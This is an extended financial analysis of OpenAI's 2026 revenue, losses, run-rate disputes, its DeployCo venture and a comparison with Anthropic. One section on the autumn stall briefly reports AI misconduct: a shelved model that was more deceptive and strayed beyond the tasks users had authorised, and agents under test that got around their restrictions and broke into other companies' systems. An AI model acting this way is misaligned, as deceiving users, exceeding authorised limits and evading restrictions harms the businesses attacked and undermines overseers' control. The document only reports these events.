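The two explanations are compatible, since a company that could easily reach customers on its own would not need to pay so much for help. OpenAI seems to have had a strong bargaining position when it sold its own shares and a much weaker one when it asked buyout firms to fund a new consultancy at a $10 billion valuation. The guarantee is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI was running out of money. More likely, OpenAI wanted these partners quickly and would not give up control to get them.

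### What OpenAI's accounts could reveal

A few undisclosed details would help to show how much of the return is a financing cost and how much is a fee.

- **Who owes the return.** The Next Web assumes that OpenAI covers any shortfall. If only DeployCo owes the money, OpenAI can lose its stake but nothing more, and "guarantee" is too strong a word.
- **How OpenAI books the investors' stake.** Under American accounting rules, shares that a company must buy back on a set date generally count as a liability, while shares that holders may choose to hand back fall between debt and equity. OpenAI already has some investments in the second category. It allocated $3.95 billion of its 2025 loss to them, according to capefearadvisors, in *OpenAI, adding it up*. Booking DeployCo's investors as a liability would support the view that the deal is a loan in disguise. The Next Web expects accounting and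 securities regulators to take an interest.
- **Whether the partners must buy anything.** Minimum purchases, or payments that depend on introductions, would be good evidence of a fee, but no published term includes either.
- **How much the partners' companies spend.** If they provide most of DeployCo's revenue, OpenAI is getting the access it paid for. If most customers come from elsewhere, the investors mainly supplied money.

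OpenAI must publish a prospectus before it can sell shares to the public. Friar told employees in August that the company would be public in 2027, according to Wheatley, so some of these terms could become public then. But a $4 billion investment is small compared with $665 billion of purchase commitments, and OpenAI may describe it in only a few lines.

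## How much of OpenAI's revenue comes from businesses

All three explanations of DeployCo depend on the premise that OpenAI wanted a larger share of its revenue to come from businesses. According to its executives, that share rose from about 40% at the start of 2026 to more than half by August, three months after DeployCo launched.

| Date | Share of revenue from businesses | Who gave it, and where |
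| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of 2026 | 40% | Friar, looking back at a shareholder meeting in August |
| 8 April | More than 40% | Dresser, on OpenAI's website |
| 14 August | More than half | Friar, at the same shareholder meeting |
| 4 November | More than half | Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, on stage at a Wall Street Journal conference |

In April, Dresser expected business revenue to match consumer revenue by the end of the year. Friar had told CNBC the same, according to IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), which relays CNBC's report of the August meeting. At that meeting, Friar said that enterprise had "accelerated much faster than expected", according to an attendee who spoke to reporters and is cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. Dresser had left the company the day before, after eight months in the job,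 so OpenAI's leaders had a reason to stress good news.

Brockman's statement that most of OpenAI's revenue comes from enterprise sales is the easiest to verify because he made it in public. Reuters reported it, as did 凤凰网科技 in *OpenAI总裁称公司大部分收入来自企业销售，预计2027年做好上市准备* (2026). According to 吕's *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (2026), Brockman also admitted that the first half of the year had been hard.

### What a rising share can hide

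The share of a company's revenue that comes from businesses can rise because business sales grow or because consumer sales fall. Suppose a company earns $40 from businesses and $60 from consumers. If business sales grow to $60 and consumer sales stay the same, the business share reaches 50% and total revenue rises by a fifth. The share also reaches 50% if consumer sales fall to $40 while business sales stay the same, but total revenue then falls by a fifth.

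OpenAI's total revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter to about $10 billion in the third, so its consumer sales cannot have collapsed, but a simple calculation seems to suggest that they nearly stalled. If businesses provided 40% of second-quarter revenue, they paid OpenAI $2.68 billion. If that doubled to $5.36 billion in the third quarter, it would be about 54% of the total. Consumer revenue would then have grown only 15%, from $4.02 billion to $4.64 billion. OpenAI has published none of these amounts except, in effect, the 40%.

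The calculation depends on whether enterprise quarterly revenue or the enterprise run rate doubled. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026) reports Brockman's remark that the enterprise business doubled in the third quarter. GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026) describes it as twice the size of the quarter before, which sounds like quarterly revenue. But Wheatley's *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investors in the autumn that its enterprise run rate had grown 107% during the quarter and its total run rate 77%, so "doubled" almost certainly refers to the run rate.

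A business whose monthly sales double between June and September does not double its quarterly revenue, because its July sales are still fairly close to June's. OpenAI's total run rate grew 77% over the quarter, while its quarterly revenue grew only about 49%. Enterprise revenue for the quarter therefore probably less than doubled, and the 54% figure is too high unless businesses already provided more than 40% of revenue in the second quarter.

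Businesses almost certainly provided more than 40% of OpenAI's revenue at the end of June. If their share had been 40%, growth of 107% for enterprise and 77% overall would have raised it to only 47% by the end of September. Friar's August statement requires an even higher starting share than Brockman's. According to Sacra, by mid-August the total run rate had grown 35% since the start of the quarter and the enterprise run rate 50%. That growth would raise a 45% share to half, so businesses must have provided at least 45% at the end of June for Friar to be right. Dresser's "more than 40%" in April is compatible with that.

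If the business share started at 45%, it would have reached about 53% by the end of September, and the consumer run rate would have grown by about half in three months. This fits with *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report whose sources said that OpenAI's consumer side had added more revenue in the third quarter than in all of 2025. The business share rose over the summer because business sales grew even faster than consumer sales.

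However, the reports disagree about growth in July. IT之家 reports that consumer revenue grew 20% that month and enterprise revenue 32%. 杨's *OpenAI企业业务“势头强劲”， CFO：7月环比增长32%*, citing a later CNBC report of a talk by Friar, gives the 20% as growth in the total run rate, as does The Next Web. 智东西's *OpenAI被曝ARR破2000亿，官宣首席营收官再换帅* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of an internal memo that put total growth at "more than 20%". The 20% is probably the total. If so, consumer revenue grew roughly 10% in July, which is still fast for a single month.

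OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). While total revenue is flat, the business share can rise only if consumer revenue falls, so any further increase in the share since September would be much less welcome than the summer's.

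### How $70 billion became $50 billion

On 29 September Mills reported that OpenAI's total annualised revenue had reached almost $70 billion, but on 8 October the Financial Times reported that it had been approaching $50 billion at the end of September. A person familiar with the matter confirmed the lower figure to Reuters, whose story KSL published as *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*.

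OpenAI had not lost $20 billion of sales in nine days. The two figures came from different ways of counting, but the accounts of who produced the higher one conflict. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, collects them:

- Reuters reported that OpenAI itself had indicated the $70 billion to investors at a separate event.
- The Financial Times attributed it to OpenAI's investors, who were trying to compare the company directly with Anthropic.
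- A source told CNN that the figure did not come from OpenAI.
- A person who knew about OpenAI's communications told The Information that it was one unnamed investor's estimate. Friar had put the run rate's growth over the third quarter at 70%, and the investor worked from that.

The Information also reported that OpenAI did not dispute the earlier figures. Even if the $70 billion figure did not come from OpenAI, the company apparently did not challenge it for more than a week while raising money.

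The correction worsened a bad day for technology shares. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 1.25%, its largest one-day drop since mid-August, and the broader S&P 500 fell 0.5%. Wheatley noted that both had opened lower before the Financial Times published its story and fell faster afterwards. CoreWeave lost 8% and Oracle 5.5%. Both depend on OpenAI to pay for data centres, so it mattered to investors whether OpenAI's revenue was $50 billion or $70 billion. Intel, which Wheatley does not link to OpenAI in the same way, fell 5.3%, so some of the selling was probably about AI in general.

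The next day Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected its run rate to reach $70 billion or more after all, but by the end of December. People familiar with the matter said OpenAI had given investors this forecast in its latest funding round and expected most of the growth to come from enterprise customers. To reach $70 billion from $50 billion, OpenAI would need to grow 40% in three months, and since the run rate had not moved by the end of November, all of that growth would have to come in December.

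### What happens to a $100 sale

Much of the confusion comes from sales through cloud providers. A business can buy an AI model directly from its developer or through a provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which bills the customer and keeps a cut. If the customer pays $100, the provider might keep $16, roughly the rate Reuters calculated for Anthropic's partners. The developer can record the sale in two ways.

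| | Gross reporting | Net reporting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $100 | $84 |
| Cloud provider's cut, recorded as a cost | $16 | $0 |
| Left to cover all other costs | $84 | $84 |

The AI company keeps $84 either way. Gross reporting makes its sales look larger but its profit margin smaller.

American accounting rules allow both methods because they fit different kinds of sale. A company that controls the service until the customer receives it is the seller and should record the full price. If the cloud provider is the seller and the AI company only supplies it, the AI company should record just its own share. The choice depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product, according to the accounting professor Francine McKenna, cited in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). Two companies with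 different contracts can therefore sell similar products through the same provider and correctly report different revenue.

Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of these sales. OpenAI has done this for years. When its annualised revenue was $3.4 billion, The Information reported that about 5% came from its share of Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models to Azure cloud customers.

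Reuters found that cloud partners accounted for half of Anthropic's revenue last year and kept about 16% of that half, so reporting revenue net of their share would have lowered the total by about 8%. If those proportions still held in July, Anthropic's annualised revenue of $65 billion would have been about $60 billion on a net basis. That would still have been well above OpenAI's run rate, which was below $60 billion even in September.

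The adjustment for OpenAI apparently went the other way, adding nearly $20 billion, or 40%. Gross reporting can add that much only if partners sell a lot of OpenAI's models and OpenAI keeps little of the price. A company that keeps $84 of each $100 adds $16 by switching to gross reporting, but one that keeps $20 adds $80. Dina explains that OpenAI stopped receiving revenue from Azure's sales around April, when it and Microsoft revised their agreement. If the investors included those sales in full in their estimate, they counted money OpenAI never received.

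### Whether the $40 billion figure was comparable

There is a simpler explanation for the $70 billion. In mid-August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) and other articles reported a run rate of more than $40 billion. An investor who heard Friar say that the run rate had grown 70% could have multiplied $40 billion by 1.7 to get $68 billion, the figure Wheatley gives for the higher estimate.

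That estimate would have counted the growth in July and part of August twice, because Friar's 70% was growth since the end of June and the $40 billion was a later figure that already included some of it.

Working backwards from $50 billion gives a more consistent history. The run rates and shares in the table are calculated from the growth rates that Friar and others reported. They assume that businesses provided 45% of revenue at the end of June, the lowest share compatible with her August statement.

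| Date in 2026 | Growth in total since end of June | Growth in enterprise since end of June | Implied run rate | Implied business share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of June | – | – | $29 billion | 45% |
| July | 20% | 32% | $35 billion | 50% |
| Mid-August | 35% | 50% | $40 billion | 50% |
| End of September | 70% | 100% | $50 billion | 53% |

Growth from $40 billion in mid-August to $50 billion at the end of September is 25%. This is consistent with Friar's 70%, since growth of 35% followed by another 26% compounds to 70%.

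A person with knowledge of the $40 billion figure told The Information that it included the discontinued Azure revenue, which would make it too high to compare with the $50 billion. This is hard to reconcile with the table, because OpenAI's run rate without Azure should already have been close to $40 billion in mid-August. If the $40 billion was July's figure, according to Sacra, Azure could account for about $5 billion of it. It is also strange that a run rate for July or August would include revenue that ended around April. Someone must have added it back, perhaps to keep the figure comparable with older ones.

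It is unclear whether the $40 billion and $50 billion figures are on the same basis. The 25% could be slightly too low, but the error would be only a few billion dollars, which is not enough to raise $50 billion to $70 billion.

OpenAI's third-quarter revenue, which became public in November, also supports the lower figure. It was reportedly about $10 billion. A steady rise in the annual run rate from $29 billion to $50 billion would have brought in about $9.9 billion over the quarter, while a rise from $40 billion to $68 billion would have brought in about $13.5 billion.

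Run rates are also confusing when executives use them loosely. In late July Friar told employees that annualised recurring revenue that month had already exceeded the total for the second quarter, according to a CNBC report relayed by Quartz (2026). Taken literally, this means very little, because annualised revenue almost always exceeds a single quarter's revenue. She may have meant that OpenAI had added more annualised revenue in July than in the whole second quarter. That would be impressive, and it is plausible, because growth of 20% in July would have added about $6 billion.

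### How far to trust 40% and 50%

OpenAI does not publish segment accounts, which would show the revenue of each part of its business under a fixed definition. The 40% figure is still fairly reliable as an approximation, because Dresser published it under her own name and it agrees with Friar's recollection that the year began at 60–40. But both executives work from the same internal figures, so their agreement is a weak check on how OpenAI classifies its customers.

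The claim that businesses provide more than half of OpenAI's revenue also has good support. Two senior executives made it, one of them in public, and the reported growth rates make it possible. But the margin is thin. The table implies that businesses provided about 53% of revenue at the end of September and, because the share was lower in July, only about half over the whole quarter. If OpenAI counted just $300 million of quarterly revenue from individuals as enterprise revenue, the actual business share would be three percentage points lower.

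Codex is the most likely source of such an error. Freelance programmers may pay for it themselves and use it for work, and a company could reasonably classify them as either consumer or enterprise customers. If OpenAI counts all Codex revenue as enterprise, the product's rapid growth would raise the business share even when the buyers are individuals. OpenAI could also have changed its classification rules between April and August without anyone outside the company knowing.

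The end of the Azure payments could have the opposite effect. OpenAI presumably counted its cut of Microsoft's sales as business revenue. If those payments were part of the 40% at the start of the year, OpenAI's other business sales had to make up for their loss before the share could rise, so the shift towards businesses was larger than the headline figures suggest.

OpenAI's executives say that businesses now provide roughly half of its revenue, up from about two-fifths. The claim is believable, but their figures are too imprecise to show whether the share is 48% or 53%.

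## Whether revenue is catching up with costs

Between the first and third quarters of 2026, OpenAI's revenue grew faster than its costs, by about 75% compared with about 65%. But costs started out more than twice as high as revenue, so the gap between them widened from about $7 billion a quarter to almost $11 billion.

### The first three quarters of 2026

OpenAI gave these results to its investors, and reporters learned of them from documents and unnamed people. *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026) relays The Information's first-quarter figures. *OpenAI二季度营收增长18%，但亏损加剧* (CBINEWS, 2026) gives the second-quarter operating loss, and *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026) gives the third-quarter pay in shares. Both summarise the Wall Street Journal. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives the adjusted losses for the second and third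 quarters. Entries marked "about" are calculated from the others. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 5.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Costs, leaving out pay in shares | about 12.7 | about 16.8 | about 20.9 |
| Adjusted operating loss | about 7.0 | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| Adjusted operating margin | about −123% | −150% | −109% |
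| Pay in shares | 2.3 | about 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Operating loss with pay in shares | 9.3 | 12.3 | 13.5 |

In the third quarter, revenue rose by $3.3 billion and costs by about $4.1 billion, so the adjusted loss grew by $0.8 billion. But OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar of sales, down from $1.50 in the second quarter. Including stock compensation, it lost $1.35 per dollar. Stock compensation is a real cost to OpenAI's owners because new shares reduce their percentage stakes in the company.

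The improvement looks less impressive compared with the first quarter, when OpenAI lost about $1.23 per dollar of sales. Costs also rose by about $4.1 billion in the second quarter, while revenue grew by only $1 billion. The third quarter was better because OpenAI sold more, and these totals show no sign that it slowed its spending. If costs keep rising at this pace, OpenAI has to add more than $4 billion of revenue every quarter to keep its loss from growing, and it has never added that much in one quarter.

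### Why the loss differs from the cash burn

OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in cash in the first quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in first quarter of 2026, The Information reports* (2026). Its operating loss was $9.3 billion. Its net loss was more than $21.3 billion, but about $12.4 billion of that came from changes in the estimated value of investors' convertible rights and warrants, which used no cash.

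Stock compensation accounts for $2.3 billion of the difference between the operating loss and the cash burn. The other $3.3 billion is probably mostly due to timing. OpenAI records computing costs when it uses the computing power, which may be before it pays the bill. When a customer pays in January for a year of ChatGPT seats, OpenAI receives all the cash then but records the revenue month by month.

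Later in the year, the timing of payments seems to have worked against OpenAI. On 1 December, The Information reported that the company expected to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than its earlier forecast (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter, which leaves about $41 billion for the other three, or nearly $14 billion a quarter. That average is more than the adjusted loss in either the second or the third quarter. OpenAI may have been paying bills from earlier months, or paying in advance for equipment and capacity it will use later.

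### What lifted revenue over the summer

The second quarter had disappointed investors. Revenue grew 18%, about half the rate of the first quarter. CoreWeave, the chipmaker Micron and Palantir all grew faster, according to Wheatley (2026) in *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses*. OpenAI told investors that growth had picked up since it launched new models in July, but gave no numbers. The third-quarter results confirmed that growth had picked up.

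The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the rebound to demand for the newer models and for enterprise products. Bloomberg also cited price cuts and agents. According to the summary in 金融界, demand for recent models, including image models, raised API revenue, and some companies came to OpenAI looking for a cheaper substitute for Claude. The summary also reports that OpenAI had moved resources into Codex and dropped other projects, including a video app.

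Most of this explanation comes from OpenAI's call with investors or from people who know its finances, so it may overstate the effect of the company's decisions. The point about Claude is better supported because the Journal took it from third-party data. The accounts don't include how much revenue each cause added, and the causes are hard to separate because OpenAI released new models and cut prices within weeks of each other.

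Consumers contributed more than these explanations suggest. ChatGPT had nearly 100 million paying users in the third quarter, compared with the 50 million subscribers OpenAI reported in March. The later count may include workplace seats, but the increase is still large.

Those users were still only 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users. OpenAI has to pay for the computing power that the rest use, which CBINEWS describes as a continuing subsidy to hundreds of millions of people. Altman once called advertising a "last resort" (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*), but it now pays for part of the subsidy. Annualised ad revenue had reached $3 billion by early December, three times the August figure (박, 2026, *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*). That is a little under $3 a year for each of the roughly 1.1 billion people who don't pay.

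### What price cuts do to margins

Running its models cost OpenAI $3.5 billion in the first quarter. That left $2.2 billion of the $5.7 billion in revenue, a gross margin of 39%.

The 39% margin for the first quarter of 2026 is higher than the 33% that 龙 gives for the same quarter of 2025, but lower than the 42% that 张 (2026) gives for 2025 as a whole in *OpenAI营收增速放缓亏损扩大，万亿估值面临压力测试*. Both sources can be right if the margin rose during 2025 and then fell. However, OpenAI's internal documents give an adjusted margin of 33% for all of 2025, so the sources are probably using different definitions.

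Price cuts reduce the margin unless running costs fall as well. Suppose a customer pays $100 for tokens that cost OpenAI $61 to produce, a 39% margin. If OpenAI cuts the price by 20%, as it did in July with GPT-5.6 Terra, the customer pays $80. OpenAI's gross profit falls from $39 to $19, so it has to sell about twice as many tokens to earn the same amount. After an 80% cut, like the one for the cheaper Luna, the customer would pay $20 and OpenAI would lose $41.

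Luna was presumably already much cheaper to run than OpenAI's average model, and OpenAI attributed its July price cuts to lower running costs. If those costs fell by as much as the prices, the margin did not change. 张 warns that the cuts could reduce it. Press accounts of the third quarter give no gross margin, but the totals are mildly reassuring. If OpenAI had been selling many extra tokens below cost, its costs should have grown faster than in the previous quarter, and they grew by about the same amount. A fall in some other expense could have hidden such losses, though.

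Most of OpenAI's spending goes to things other than running its models. In the first quarter, it spent $8.6 billion on research and development, including training new models, and about $2.9 billion on other costs, such as sales and administration. A better gross margin would help but could not eliminate the loss alone, because the quarter's revenue would not have covered research and development even if the models had cost nothing to run. To break even, OpenAI needs either far more revenue for the same research spending or slower growth in that spending.

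### Why growth stopped in the autumn

OpenAI's annualised revenue stalled at $50 billion in October and November, nearly 20% below what the company had expected for the fourth quarter, according to the Journal's report of 3 December. That implies it had hoped for about $62 billion. Both consumers and businesses spent less than OpenAI had expected in those months, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles*.

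The Journal's sources mainly blamed the weak reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. This can explain only part of the problem, because OpenAI launched the model in November, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). The model can't have hurt October sales unless customers held back while they waited for it.

The price cuts could account for some of the rest. A customer who moved from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol in late September and used the same number of tokens would have paid half as much. GPT-6.1 Sol also halved the price of repeated text, which makes up most of the spending on coding agents. Programmers who moved to it from GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore have had to use almost four times as many tokens for OpenAI to earn the same revenue from them. So business use may have grown quickly while revenue stayed flat. But token prices don't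 explain why individual subscribers also spent less than expected.

OpenAI also lacked a product it had planned to sell. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 28 September) says the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model in its most capable line that was due out in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. Judging by the dates, its absence seems a better explanation for a weak October than the disappointing launch of GPT-6.2.

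This was the second time in a few months that OpenAI had slowed its work on models for safety reasons. Over the summer it paused development of some new models and tightened its monitoring after agents it was testing got around their restrictions and broke into other companies' systems, according to CBINEWS. In November OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

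In these two cases OpenAI accepted a delay rather than relax its safety standards, even though it badly needed growth. The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra may not have hurt its commercial interests. A bank that lets an agent into its payment systems has good reason to avoid a model that exceeds its instructions, and one serious accident could lose OpenAI more business than a late release would.

OpenAI responded to the Journal's report by telling the Journal and Fortune about newer sources of income, namely its advertising business and its plans in cybersecurity (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*; Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). Advertising has grown fast but is still only about 6% of annualised revenue. If total revenue stayed flat while advertising grew, the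 rest of the business may have shrunk slightly.

Despite the stall, OpenAI could still meet its 2026 revenue forecast of about $35 billion. It had earned $22.4 billion by the end of September, and it would earn almost all of the remaining $12.6 billion if revenue stayed at an annual rate of $50 billion. If it meets the forecast and quarterly costs rise by another $4.1 billion, its adjusted loss for the fourth quarter will be about $12.4 billion. That would be $1.5 billion more than in the third quarter, although the loss per dollar of sales would fall to just under a dollar.

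### How Anthropic's results compare

Anthropic had to publish its results before listing its shares, so its figures are more reliable than the leaked ones from OpenAI. In the third quarter, it had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Its way of counting partner sales makes its revenue look larger than OpenAI's method would, but does not change the loss.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
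| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $10.0 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | nearly 50% | about 47% |
| Operating loss, with pay in shares | $13.5 billion | $0.567 billion |
| Operating loss per dollar of sales | $1.35 | $0.03 |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |

OpenAI spent about a third more than Anthropic and took in about 40% less. The operating losses are a safer comparison than the adjusted margins, because each company decides which costs to leave out of its adjusted margin. CBINEWS noted in August that Anthropic's method was unclear, although the company had previously left out stock-based compensation.

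Part of the difference comes from the cost of OpenAI's free users. Anthropic also told investors that it had become better at using its computing power. But judging by OpenAI's own figures, free users can't be the whole explanation, because in the first quarter it spent more than twice as much on research as on running its models for all users, paying or free.

OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than Anthropic's in the third quarter, a large change from the second, when Anthropic's revenue rose 144% and overtook OpenAI's. But because Anthropic was already larger, it added about $5.4 billion while OpenAI added $3.3 billion. Anthropic's lead widened from $4.9 billion to about $7 billion.

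Investors have nevertheless valued the two companies at similar amounts. Anthropic listed on 19 November at $1.5 trillion and was trading at about $1.4 trillion in early December, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Anthropic was therefore valued at about 21 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, and OpenAI at about 31 times. An investor in both told the Financial Times, which Dina quotes, that they "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another". Investors who buy at OpenAI's price have to believe that it will grow much faster than Anthropic or that its losses are paying for something Anthropic lacks.

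### Cash, commitments and the delayed listing

OpenAI's finances have changed a great deal since it negotiated the DeployCo deal, partly for the better. The spring column below gives the forecasts and balances described earlier, and the later column draws on reports that Dina, 박 and Radar Digital summarise.

| | Spring 2026 | December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected revenue, 2026 | $30 billion | $35 billion |
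| Expected revenue, 2027 | $62 billion | $105 billion |
| Expected cash burn, 2026 | $25 billion | $45 billion |
| Expected cash burn, 2027 | $57 billion | $40 billion |
| Cash | $73 billion (end of March, with securities) | More than $130 billion (end of September) |
| Compute commitments | $665 billion (end of 2025) | About $750 billion |
| Valuation | $852 billion | $1.25 trillion |
| Planned listing | Perhaps late 2026 | 2027 |

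OpenAI now expects to beat its 2026 revenue forecast by $5 billion, which has eased the fear that slow sales would leave it short. It also has more cash than in March, despite its spending since then. Much of the increase probably came from investors in the March round, who had not yet paid in all their money at that point.

Friar's reported worry about paying for future computing contracts has eased only for the near term. If OpenAI burns about $14 billion in the fourth quarter and $40 billion in 2027, the $130 billion and the $11 billion it has raised since will have shrunk to about $87 billion by the end of 2027. In the spring it expected to burn $85 billion in 2028, so the money would last until about the end of that year, roughly the same as in the spring forecasts. Meanwhile, the commitments have grown by $85 billion. If OpenAI had to pay the $750 billion in equal parts from 2027 to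 2030, it would owe about $188 billion a year, almost four times its current annualised revenue. The payments probably rise over time, so it would owe less than that in the early years and more in the later ones.

Raising money has also become harder. OpenAI accepted a lower valuation than it had sought and cut the target for its autumn round from $30 billion to $20 billion. In early December it was still trying to raise the money beyond the first $11 billion and had given investors more time. It also plans to borrow, but will have to pay a high interest rate because it has no credit rating from any of the major agencies.

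Because it delayed its listing, OpenAI no longer has to get its accounts and growth figures ready for public investors by the end of 2026. But the delay let Anthropic list first. Anthropic sold $93.5 billion of shares, including extra shares after the initial sale, and raised another $26 billion privately. Fund managers who want to own a leading AI company can now buy Anthropic's shares. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless the mood around AI improves quickly.

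OpenAI is counting on $105 billion of revenue in 2027 to help meet its costs. To reach that total, annualised revenue would have to climb steadily from $50 billion at the start of the year to about $160 billion by the end. If OpenAI instead took in the $62 billion it forecast in the spring, but spent as much as it now plans to, it would burn $83 billion in 2027 rather than $40 billion.

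## Whether the Deployment Company has brought in business

OpenAI needs far more revenue from businesses to reach its 2027 target, and it set up DeployCo to help bring that in. Almost seven months after its launch, DeployCo has several hundred engineers, many from firms it bought. But OpenAI does not appear to have named any client that DeployCo itself signed, or disclosed DeployCo's revenue.

### Staff, purchases and first clients

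The Tomoro purchase has probably closed. Travers Smith, which advised Tomoro, described the deal as still subject to closing conditions. But Slaughter and May, which advised OpenAI on British competition and foreign-investment rules, wrote in an undated notice that the purchase "brought" about 150 people into DeployCo. The past tense is weak evidence on its own, but press reports in late July also said Tomoro's engineers had joined.

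On 8 July OpenAI announced that DeployCo would buy Northslope, whose founders came from Palantir. OpenAI did not disclose the price, and regulators still had to approve the deal, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026). Dina writes that Northslope adds hundreds of engineers. But Axios, which reported the story first, said only that the deal would bring DeployCo's total to hundreds, so Northslope may have far fewer.

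The fullest account of DeployCo's progress is a Wall Street Journal article from late July, summarised in 赵's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司*. DeployCo was then still choosing its first clients, and OpenAI was lending it some forward deployed engineers while it grew. DeployCo's chief technology officer, Arnaud Fournier, had led a team of more than 100 such engineers at OpenAI.

DeployCo planned to favour companies that had worked with OpenAI for a long time, which is surprising because its investors were supposed to bring it new customers. Existing clients may be easier to start with, since they already trust OpenAI and have connected some of their data. But they also already pay for OpenAI's models, so DeployCo adds revenue only if it gets them to use more.

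DeployCo has spent little of its $4 billion, unless the acquisitions of Tomoro and Northslope were very expensive. If an engineer costs $500,000 a year, including travel and support, 500 engineers cost $250 million a year, and the $4 billion would last 16 years. OpenAI presumably plans more acquisitions, but it doesn't seem to have made a third by early December.

### The $150 million partner network

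In June OpenAI started a separate programme for outside firms that sell and install its products. The OpenAI Partner Network has a budget of $150 million and three tiers (Select, Advanced and Elite), which partners climb by selling and installing more. OpenAI (2026) aims to train and certify 300,000 consultants by the end of the year. Part of the budget offsets partners' costs of delivering services and part supports their marketing, according to TechBriefly (2026), so less than $500 per consultant is left for training.

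The network could reach many more companies than DeployCo. In August 2026, OpenAI had more than two million business customers, twice as many as a year earlier (OpenAI, 2026). If DeployCo had 500 engineers in teams of three, it could serve about 167 customers at a time. If 1% of the 300,000 consultants worked full-time on OpenAI projects, that would be 3,000 people, six times as many as those 500 engineers.

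The large consultancies Bain & Company and BCG are Elite partners in OpenAI's partner programme. *IBM consultants will deploy OpenAI services* (Greiner, 2026) reports that IBM agreed in August to offer OpenAI's models through its consulting business, using engineers that OpenAI had trained. OpenAI also wants partners with as few as 100 employees, according to *OpenAI's New Partner Network* (Haranas, 2026). OpenAI has since hired several executives from Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses to run the programme and recruit more partners.

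The network makes DeployCo's contribution harder to measure. If a bank starts using OpenAI's agents after a project with BCG, OpenAI's business revenue rises without any involvement from DeployCo. OpenAI's own engineers also still work directly with clients.

### BBVA's credit-risk tool

The best example of what the engineers can do comes from BBVA, a Spanish bank. Its staff had spent months building an AI application to analyse the risk that a borrower will not repay. According to Fran Martínez López, who leads the transformation of the bank's risk department, an OpenAI engineer then showed them a different way to build it. The new design included agents used only to check what other agents produced. Accuracy rose from less than 60% to 80%.

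Checking agents help because a model that makes a mistake while writing an analysis can often spot it when it only has to review one. For example, one agent might write that a borrower's debts had fallen, and another might compare that claim with the borrower's accounts and send it back if the two don't match. Each check uses more tokens, so the design also earns OpenAI more money if the bank pays by use.

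BBVA's employees had built more than 2,900 custom versions of ChatGPT within five months of getting access, according to an earlier OpenAI case study. One already helped credit analysts gather information from scattered sources. The bank later agreed to extend ChatGPT Enterprise to all 120,000 employees, in a programme that OpenAI said would also improve the bank's risk analysis. So even a company with plenty of experience and enthusiasm had stalled, and a single engineer apparently helped it make progress again. This supports OpenAI's argument that customers lack skills rather than models.

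The case is weaker evidence for DeployCo. The engineer came from OpenAI's own programme, which Colin Jarvis runs, so the work shows that the method can succeed but not that the new company can repeat it. BBVA is also an investor in DeployCo and gains if other companies believe the story. The result is still more credible than most of OpenAI's customer stories because a named manager at the bank described it. In most of the others, the customer is anonymous or the only figures measure use.

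The accuracy figure also doesn't show how much human checking the tool still needs or what kinds of errors it makes. If the tool got 420 of every 1,000 analyses wrong before the redesign and 200 afterwards, the redesign removed about half the errors, but one analysis in five would still be wrong. A person would have to check them all unless the tool could flag the doubtful ones. And if accuracy means correctly sorting good borrowers from bad ones, and 80 of every 100 borrowers are good, a tool that approved everyone would be 80% accurate without catching any bad loans.

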